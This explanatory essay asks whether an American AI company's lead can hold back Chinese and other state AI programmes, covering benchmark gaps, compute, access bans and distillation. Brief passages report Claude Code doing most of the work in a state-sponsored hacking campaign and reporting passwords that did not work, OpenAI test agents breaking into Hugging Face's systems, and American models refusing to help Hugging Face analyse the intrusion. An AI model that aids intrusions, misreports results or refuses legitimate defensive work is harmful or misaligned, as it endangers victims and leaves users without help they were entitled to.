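# Can one company's lead in AI hold back Chinese, North Korean and other state programmes?

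## The claim that a leading company protects against rival states

A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Chinese companies follow some months behind, and Russia, Iran and North Korea have no comparable developer. Some executives and officials argue that if a responsible company, or several companies in one democratic country, can stay far enough ahead, hostile states will be unable to use AI to overpower others, or will not dare to. People use this argument to defend bans on selling chips to China, limits on who may use American models, and the fast development of the models themselves.

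A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Compute* is the processing power of the chips used to train and run a model. Training produces *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run it. American companies mostly keep their best weights to themselves and sell access to the models. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter, including to remove the developer's safeguards. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The weaker model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities, although its developer never sees the stronger model's weights.

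### The claim as its defenders put it

The fullest recent statement of this claim is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wants governments to restrict Chinese AI firms' access to chips. It competes with those firms, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion as well as a stated moral one. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and shift the balance of power between states.

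In the favourable scenario, American officials have tightened controls on chips and chipmaking tools, hindered distillation by Chinese developers, and promoted American AI at home and abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so an ability that appears in an American model in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable scenario, officials have left the gaps open. Chinese models trail by a few months, Chinese industry and the Chinese army adopt them faster than their American counterparts, and cheap Chinese systems win customers across poorer countries.

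Anthropic expects the longer lead to give democracies time to settle rules and norms for the technology before an authoritarian government could shape them. It also expects defenders of computer networks to use the stronger models to find and repair flaws before Chinese hackers have an equivalent tool. Its example is its own Mythos Preview, a model that it gave to selected partners in April 2026 and that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The company argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

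The other benefits Anthropic expects are political. It expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression, but it gives deterrence a single sentence and does not specify which acts the advantage would deter or what threat would back it up. It also expects leverage over Beijing in negotiations on AI governance and trade. Finally, it expects relief from the pressure of a close race, in which companies on both sides would test models less before release and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

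Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier explained in more detail how a lead might offer protection. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* contrasted a "bipolar" world, where both the United States and China have very powerful AI, with a "unipolar" one, where only the United States and its allies have it. He thought parity would be unstable because China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and has a larger industrial base. He also argued that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can help build better ones. He qualified these points with "might" and "possibility", and said the aim was to prevent authoritarian countries from dominating militarily while leaving them the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

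A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that countermeasures such as better cyber defence or defensive drones will work only for a country whose AI is comparable to the attacker's. From this he concluded that a coalition of democracies with "predominance in powerful AI" could defend itself against autocracies and also contain them.

The idea behind this claim predates the rivalry with China, and in one early version the feared rival was Google, a California company. On 25 May 2015, some months before they and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose results would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email appears in Internal Tech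 Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of messages from court records.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes the same kind of argument, that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had justified frontier work mainly on research grounds, arguing that some dangers and safety methods appear only in large models.

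By 2024 Altman was making the argument about governments. In a newspaper article, he urged steps to make "democratic AI" prevail over "authoritarian AI" (reported in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). President Trump has made a version of the same argument, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

The same description therefore covers two claims, that a careful company should lead careless ones and that democracies should lead autocracies. If OpenAI were a year ahead of Anthropic and both were two years ahead of every Chinese developer, this would satisfy the claim about democracies but might not satisfy Anthropic's claim about safety-focused labs. An argument about rival states needs the claim about democracies, and a company that uses it to defend its own position must also claim that the national lead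 depends on that company.

### What "dominance" means

*Market dominance* is a large share of users or revenue. A *capability lead* is how many months earlier one developer or country reaches a given level of ability than another. Control of a *chokepoint* means controlling an input that others need and only one or a few suppliers can provide. The standard example is the Dutch company ASML, which, as the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours explains, is the only builder of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Different firms in different countries can hold these forms of dominance, since ASML trains no frontier models and OpenAI doesn't make such machines.

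A capability lead means little without more detail. In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while another uses AI in more factories and vehicles. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. Anthropic partly allows for this by listing domestic adoption, worldwide distribution and political resilience as fronts of the competition alongside model intelligence, though it ranks intelligence first.

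### What "holding back" means

The phrase covers four different effects on a rival state:

- *Slowing a programme*: the rival reaches a given ability later than it otherwise would.
- *Denying an input*: the rival cannot get something it wants, such as advanced chips or access to an American model. This may slow the programme, or the rival may find a substitute.
- *Deterring use*: the rival has the ability but refrains from using it, because it fears the response.
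- *Withstanding use*: the rival has the ability and uses it, and the defenders keep the damage small.

Slowing a rival state's AI programme, deterring its attacks and defending against them are different effects, and different evidence bears on each. A ban on chip sales might slow a programme by a year without deterring any attacks. A well-defended power grid might withstand an attack by a state whose programme nobody has slowed.

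Market dominance alone achieves none of the four. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours, yet their best models are only about half a year behind. Lost income could in principle leave a rival short of research money, but Alibaba and Tencent can fund their research from other businesses, and Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Market dominance also doesn't deprive rivals of chips. Governments do that through *export controls*, laws that require a licence before listed goods, software or services may go to listed countries or buyers. Having more ChatGPT users doesn't deter a general from using AI in a cyberattack or protect a hospital under attack.

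Revenue can pay for chips and research, and Anthropic counts capital among American companies' main advantages. Market dominance can therefore help produce a capability lead, but any protection has to come from the lead. Amodei disagrees on this point with those who want to sell American chips widely so that the world depends on American technology. He compares selling chips to China on that theory to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

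### What counts as a state programme

A *state programme* is AI work that a government runs, funds or can command, including work inside nominally private firms. The inclusion of private firms matters most for China, where most frontier developers are either large private technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, or start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party, and reports that the Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's staff seemed to him to be curious researchers who want to make useful technology, and that he saw the danger in the government to which they are "beholden".

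A government can have the power to compel a company to hand over a model without directing the company's research or funding it. That power is enough for the argument about protection, since it gives the government use of whatever the company builds. Measures against "the Chinese programme" therefore fall on firms that mainly serve ordinary customers.

In North Korea the state itself runs AI work, and there is no comparable private sector; Amodei writes that the country has "no significant AI industry at all". A leading company is far ahead of North Korea, but its lead may not hold the state back, because a government without a frontier developer can still use models that others have built.

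### The argument in five premises

Defenders seldom set the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it needs five premises, and the conclusion depends on all of them together.

1. **There is a lead.** American companies must be ahead of rival states in abilities that bear on security, by a margin long enough to be useful. How long that is depends on the purpose. If defenders need nine months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, a lead of six months leaves them exposed for the last three.

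2. **Rivals cannot quickly copy, steal or buy their way past it.** Distillation, stolen weights, departing employees, open-weight releases, smuggled chips and rented data centres are all possible routes. Anthropic does not claim that these routes are closed today. It attributes the closeness of Chinese models largely to distillation and evasion of the chip controls, and its lead of 12 to 24 months is a forecast of what could follow if governments acted against both. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

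3. **The lead can be turned into protection.** Somebody has to convert better models into repaired software, working weapons, credible threats or agreements with other governments. Bauschard finds the usual argument incomplete here. Drones directed by AI still require minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and military units that can move them, and a country can be ahead in models and behind in several of these.

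4. **Those who control the lead would use it to protect others.** "Those" may mean a company's executives, its owners or the government that has authority over it. Defenders of the claim do not take their good conduct for granted. Amodei puts democratic governments and AI companies themselves on his list of actors who might misuse powerful AI to seize power, and he adds that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. The worry arose inside OpenAI early on. In September 2017 two of its founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk, in another of the messages that Internal Tech Emails reprints, that the structure then under negotiation could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work.

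5. **Seeking the lead does not create a greater danger than the one it averts.** Haste could produce systems that their own makers cannot control, a concern that has led Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to call for slower development that would still preserve the American lead. A rival could also react badly. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders, if they believed American companies were close to a lasting advantage, might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before it was too late. Anthropic expects the opposite effect from a large lead, with less pressure to cut corners and better prospects for talks with Beijing on safety.

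## How far ahead American companies are

American companies lead Chinese ones by roughly four to eight months in most measurements from 2026. The figure varies with the test, the date and the models compared. Even eight months is well short of the 12 to 24 month lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028.

### Measuring a gap in months

Researchers measure the lead in months by giving American and Chinese models the same *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. They take the best Chinese score and look up when an American model first matched or beat it. If an American model first reached a score in January and a Chinese model first reached it in June, the gap is five months.

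Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, measures the gap between American and Chinese models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and counts the time since the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that topped the index was American, and the gap averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

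The gap grows by a day each day until Chinese developers release a model better than their previous best, which cuts the gap by weeks or months.

Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and other estimates give about 15. At that pace, a seven-month lead should amount to 8 or 9 points. Scores from April 2026, in a later Epoch AI table, come close to this. The Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and it scored 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35, or 7.75 points higher.

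Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score on 18 November 2025. Dividing the 7.75-point gap by the yearly rise gives a longer lag of about six and a half months. The two estimates differ because American scores rise in jumps, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45, almost two points more than Kimi later did.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is almost as high as Epoch's central estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch also revises old scores as it adds tests. It put DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6 in one table and 146.5 in a later one, a difference equal to about a month and a half of progress.

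Epoch separately measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whatever country they come from. Since January 2026 the average lag has been four months, or 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is close to a second measure of the gap between the countries. But the two averages, seven months and four, don't show that the gap has narrowed, because they cover different periods and some of the best open-weight models in earlier years were American, above all Meta's Llama series.

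### Tests by the American and British governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. In a report of 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from exam scoring, which treats each AI model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving each field equal weight.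 On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's own report had suggested a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, its model was about level with American models only two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, and the list included some that developers could not have trained on. One of these, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one public mathematics contest, both scored 96%.

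CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released in June. CAISI judged its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. Zhipu again rated its model more highly, placing its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in this field. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives the details. The institute ran 70 tests of narrow cyber skills and matched open-weight models to the closed models with the most similar results. GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic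 had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack rather than one step.

In July 2026 some commentators said that the American lead had gone. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at building the visible parts of websites. The ranking came from Arena, a service where people compare different models' answers and vote for the better one.

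A week later the two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published cyber tests of the same model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models. One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that let the attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none. In another test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

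UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months, although The Decoder, a technology news site, thought they fitted AISI's range of four to seven months. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. A model can therefore be clearly behind the frontier and still be able to break into a small, badly defended network. These tests are more informative about protection against rival states than a vote on web design is.

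### Readings from October and November 2026

Later estimates of the lead are mostly a little longer. Barry applied Epoch's method to cyber tests alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field, was six to seven months behind. On 12 November the writer Dan Wang put the overall lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution.

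At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. This 18-point gap can't be compared with the 8-point gap on Epoch's index because the scales are unrelated, and Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. The article also warned that tighter rules on chips and distillation might lead to a gap of up to nine months. Its main evidence for the current gap was Epoch's cyber figure, which it presented as a general one.

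Other outlets, by contrast, reported that the gap narrowed during the year. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

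These percentages conflict less with the estimates in months than they seem to. Once the best models solve nearly every task in a test, a weaker model's score can be close to theirs even if they reached its level long ago. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within six points of GPT-5.5 on all five science and mathematics tests in CAISI's set, but eight months behind overall.

### What the public figures leave out

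All these comparisons use the date when the public, or at least paying customers, could first use a model, but companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to a public gap of six or seven months. The two months are a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check. The delay before release also varies from model to model, so a fixed correction can only be rough.

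Tuning models to benchmarks also distorts the comparison. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble the public tests, its scores rise faster than its general ability. All developers have some reason to do this. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Zhipu's model, suggests that Zhipu probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because the scores directly affect its share price. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this explanation, since it did best on public tests. Because of both unreleased models and tuning, the American lead in ability is probably longer than it appears from public scores.

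The lead can also be close to zero on easy tasks. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop. Most of them built a fully working site. The work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. These results help explain why American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models, but they are little evidence of who could break into a power company's network.

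American and Chinese companies can rank differently outside language models. In his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) agreed that Chinese models were behind by several months or more, but said Chinese policymakers care less about building the most capable model than about cheap models, wide use and machines that act in the physical world. The Chinese company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan thought American firms led in the software for robots and driverless cars but might struggle to match Chinese manufacturing.

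Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, warns against the opposite mistake of treating every Chinese strength as a sign that China is about to take the lead in models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to use the extra power for AI. It educates many of the world's best AI researchers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Both points seem right for the next year or two, but factories and electricity may count for more if China obtains the chips.

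### The difference in computing power

The American advantage in compute is much larger than the advantage in models, but estimates of it range between 7 to 1 and 50 to 1. Much of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. Wang's essay gives the lowest ratio for the two countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, gives a higher one and also compares single companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated the ratio for the leading labs, and 80,000 Hours gives a figure for chip production.

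| American to Chinese ratio | Source | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 3.5 to 1 | Parrack | one leading American lab and one Chinese counterpart |
| about 7 to 1 | Freedom Frequency | the compute capacity of the two countries |
| about 9 to 1 | Parrack | the AI compute of the two countries |
| about 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress, as reported by ChinaTalk | compute available to the top labs of each country, including what Chinese labs rent abroad |
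| about 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours | the AI computing power that each country makes, wherever it ends up |

The figure for production is so high because Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle chips that American companies designed. It therefore overstates the gap in what the two sides can use today, though it might matter a great deal if those supplies stopped. The ratios of 16 to 1 and 3.5 to 1 are harder to reconcile, since both compare labs. They could both be right only if the American total covers several more large labs than the Chinese one, or if the ratios are based on different definitions of a lab's compute.

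The choice between 7 and 16 affects the lead in models less than it seems to, because each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the step before. The Institute for Progress estimated from past progress that a compute ratio of 16 to 1 should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that relation also holds for smaller ratios, 7 to 1 would produce a lead of about nine months and 9 to 1 about ten.

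All of these are longer than the measured gap of six or seven months. The Institute for Progress attributes most of the shortfall to distillation. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, which a lead measured in months does not capture. If two countries had equally good models but one could run nine times as many copies, that country would have a large advantage.

### Whose lead it is

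The measurements above compare the best American and Chinese models, but the best American model has rarely come from the same company for long. On Epoch's index, Google took first place from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it 16 days later. Google led again from 18 November to 11 December, and from 19 February to 5 March 2026, when OpenAI overtook it with GPT-5.4 Pro. The lead changed at least six times in a year. In two of those changes, Google and OpenAI were less than one point apart, which Epoch would count as a tie if it were comparing countries.

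The same scores show roughly how much the national lead depended on any one company. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, the United States was five months ahead of it, because Google had passed its score in November. Without Google, the lead would have been a little over four months, since OpenAI passed the score on 11 December with GPT-5.2. Removing only OpenAI or only Anthropic would have left the lead at five months. If Anthropic had been the only American developer, the lead would have been about two and a half months, since it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February.

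This calculation is crude because it ignores unreleased models and assumes that the other companies would have worked at the same speed without the missing one. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that one American company in particular was holding China back. At least until the spring of 2026, the lasting lead belonged to the American industry as a whole, since the leading company's American competitors were only weeks behind it.

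Anthropic and OpenAI have arguably since pulled away from the rest. Anthropic had the top score on Artificial Analysis's index in November. If ChinaTalk is right about unreleased models, public rankings understate these two companies' position in particular. Their large revenues also let them buy more compute.

There is little evidence so far that Anthropic and OpenAI have moved lastingly ahead of other American companies. In April, Google's best public model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's on Epoch's index. In November, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI, Google and Meta all still had models that scored higher than the best Chinese one. Google also has a large income from other businesses to spend on AI. But if Anthropic and OpenAI do move several months ahead, the national lead will depend on them, as it did not in April, and a long pause at both would reduce it to whatever lead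 Google and Meta have.

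## Refusing access, and what rivals learn from released models

An American AI company can turn away Chinese customers without any new law, and the largest companies already do. How much this protects their lead depends on what those customers can use instead and how much rivals learn from a model once it is on sale to anyone.

### What a company can refuse

The simplest measure is to bar whole countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking China and other countries it does not serve from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Chinese firms could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a country it does not serve.

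Companies also close individual accounts, including some they have linked to North Korea. They can also offer a new model only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This is the strictest kind of refusal, because rivals cannot copy answers they never see, but the company gives up wider sales.

A ban on a country or an owner works only if the company knows who its customers are. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points, and said a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also reported finding passwords that turned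 out not to work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Claude, a leading American product, was already unavailable in China, but a state group used it anyway. Because the hackers were using Anthropic's servers, the company could notice the campaign, close the accounts and warn the targets. It could have done none of this if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. This account comes only from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its monitoring works and in warning about China.

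### Whether the customer has a substitute

Refusing access holds a customer back only if the customer has no adequate substitute, and what is adequate depends on the task. A model six months behind the frontier may be good enough for sorting through computer records but useless for finding a previously unknown flaw.

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download. Hugging Face's staff tried to examine the intrusion with American models, but the models refused to help. The records of an attack contain much the same material as the attack itself, so they probably triggered the models' safeguards against hacking. The staff used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. It was good enough for this job, although The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* noted that it was some months behind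 American models at hacking.

The Hugging Face case shows that a refusal can lead a legitimate customer to use a Chinese model within days. A military unit could download the same model just as easily. But Hugging Face was a defender with an urgent but fairly ordinary task, so the case does not show that GLM-5.2 could replace the best American models in an attack on a well-protected target.

Many software developers also find Chinese models adequate. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) repeats figures from Lawfare on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among its most popular models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most, so their choices overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

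A customer refused by one American company can also use another's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have often been only weeks apart in capability, so the customer loses little unless all of them refuse.

### How distillation works

A rival with access to a model can also distil it, which means using its answers to train another model. The rival first trains a base model on a very large body of text, until it handles language and code reasonably well. It then collects questions in the field it wants to improve, such as programming, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It throws away bad answers, which it can find by comparing mathematical answers with known solutions and by testing whether code runs. Finally, it trains the base model, called the student, on the remaining questions and answers.

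In this last stage, the student receives a question *x* and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next word more probable. For an answer with words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it reduces the sum

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

over all the words. The sum is small when the student would have been likely to write the same answer itself. After enough examples, it also answers new questions in much the way the teacher would.

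Distillation takes less compute than the teacher's developer needed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that frontier developers have no better model to imitate and have nearly exhausted the text on the internet, so they rely increasingly on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. A hard problem can take many failed attempts, and each may reveal little more than whether it worked, whereas a student can learn from every word of a finished solution. American firms now spend more than half of their compute on techniques like reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, so distillation shortens the part of the work that now uses the most compute.

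The same article describes an experiment by DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A rival would need far more data to match a frontier model on every kind of task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading American developers, says the result also depends on how much compute the rival has to train its own model.

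The gains are also uneven. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that a little data from the best model can greatly improve a skill for which a lab has not yet built its own training. A lab that already trains that skill well presumably gains less.

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics use the technique in research. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* warns that careless rules against Chinese firms could make this ordinary work look criminal. The American companies object to competitors distilling their models because their terms of service forbid it. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that such distillation is therefore a breach of contract.

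### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In a memo to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

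In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). In September, Anthropic attributed a much larger campaign to Alibaba and said that five Chinese firms together had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

| Disclosure by Anthropic | Firm | Exchanges with Claude |
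| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | about 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The figures for DeepSeek and for Alibaba in June come from The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy*, which also gives a combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax. ChinaTalk reports the September figure, which may include the June exchanges.

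Most of the activity concerned *agentic coding*, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little help. MiniMax targeted this, and in September Alibaba targeted software engineering and other long tasks. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers switch to new models too, but seldom so fast, so the speed of the switch is some of the better evidence that MiniMax wanted training data.

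Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Chinese government responded in late July by denouncing American "hegemony" in AI, saying that American firms had copied Chinese models, and threatening trade retaliation, La Nouvelle Tribune reports.

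Critics also point to how the American companies got their own data. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's complaint that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) compares distillation to American labs paying experts, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. On this view, American labs distil from people just as Chinese labs distil from American models and from each other. The comparison has no bearing on whether distillation shortens the American lead. It has some force as a point about fairness, though the experts agreed to be paid and Anthropic did not agree to train its competitors.

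Anthropic's large counts are weaker evidence on that question than they appear. Only Anthropic can see the records, and it decided which exchanges were attempts at distillation. The 28.8 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba in June come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer might reach, so Anthropic must have relied on patterns across accounts and other clues. In Moonshot's case, these included technical details of the requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

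A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much a student model learned. An exchange can be one line or a long program, and the rival may throw it away. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot made the best Chinese model of that spring. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to train one small model in its own experiment. That seems too few to explain much of its large models' general ability, although well-chosen examples could have helped with particular skills.

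Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, and their answers measurably resemble those of American models. This is consistent with distillation but does not show how much of it took place, because a model can also pick up these habits from the chatbot-written text that is now common on the web.

Anthropic also alleged that the Chinese government was complicit in Alibaba's campaign, and told the senators that the campaigns were growing in "intensity and sophistication". These claims are poor evidence of state direction, since Alibaba is rich enough to run such a campaign for commercial reasons. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had argued that the first three cases arose because independent start-ups lack good data and have no large parent company to supply it. Alibaba is itself such a company, so the accusation against it suggests that this was at most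 part of the reason.

There is better evidence that the Chinese state is interested in distillation. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* examined Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that researchers affiliated with the army, the defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were working on the technique, including ways to avoid detection. The army can also use models that commercial firms have improved through distillation.

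### How many months distillation is worth

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress. As ChinaTalk describes it, the institute started from the premise that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a 13-month lead, and estimated that distillation lets Chinese labs make up about 6.5 months of it.

If the lead grows by the same number of months with each doubling of the compute ratio *R*, it follows the formula:

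lead = 3.25 × log₂ *R*

Distillation is then worth two doublings. It helps Chinese labs as much as having four times their present compute would.

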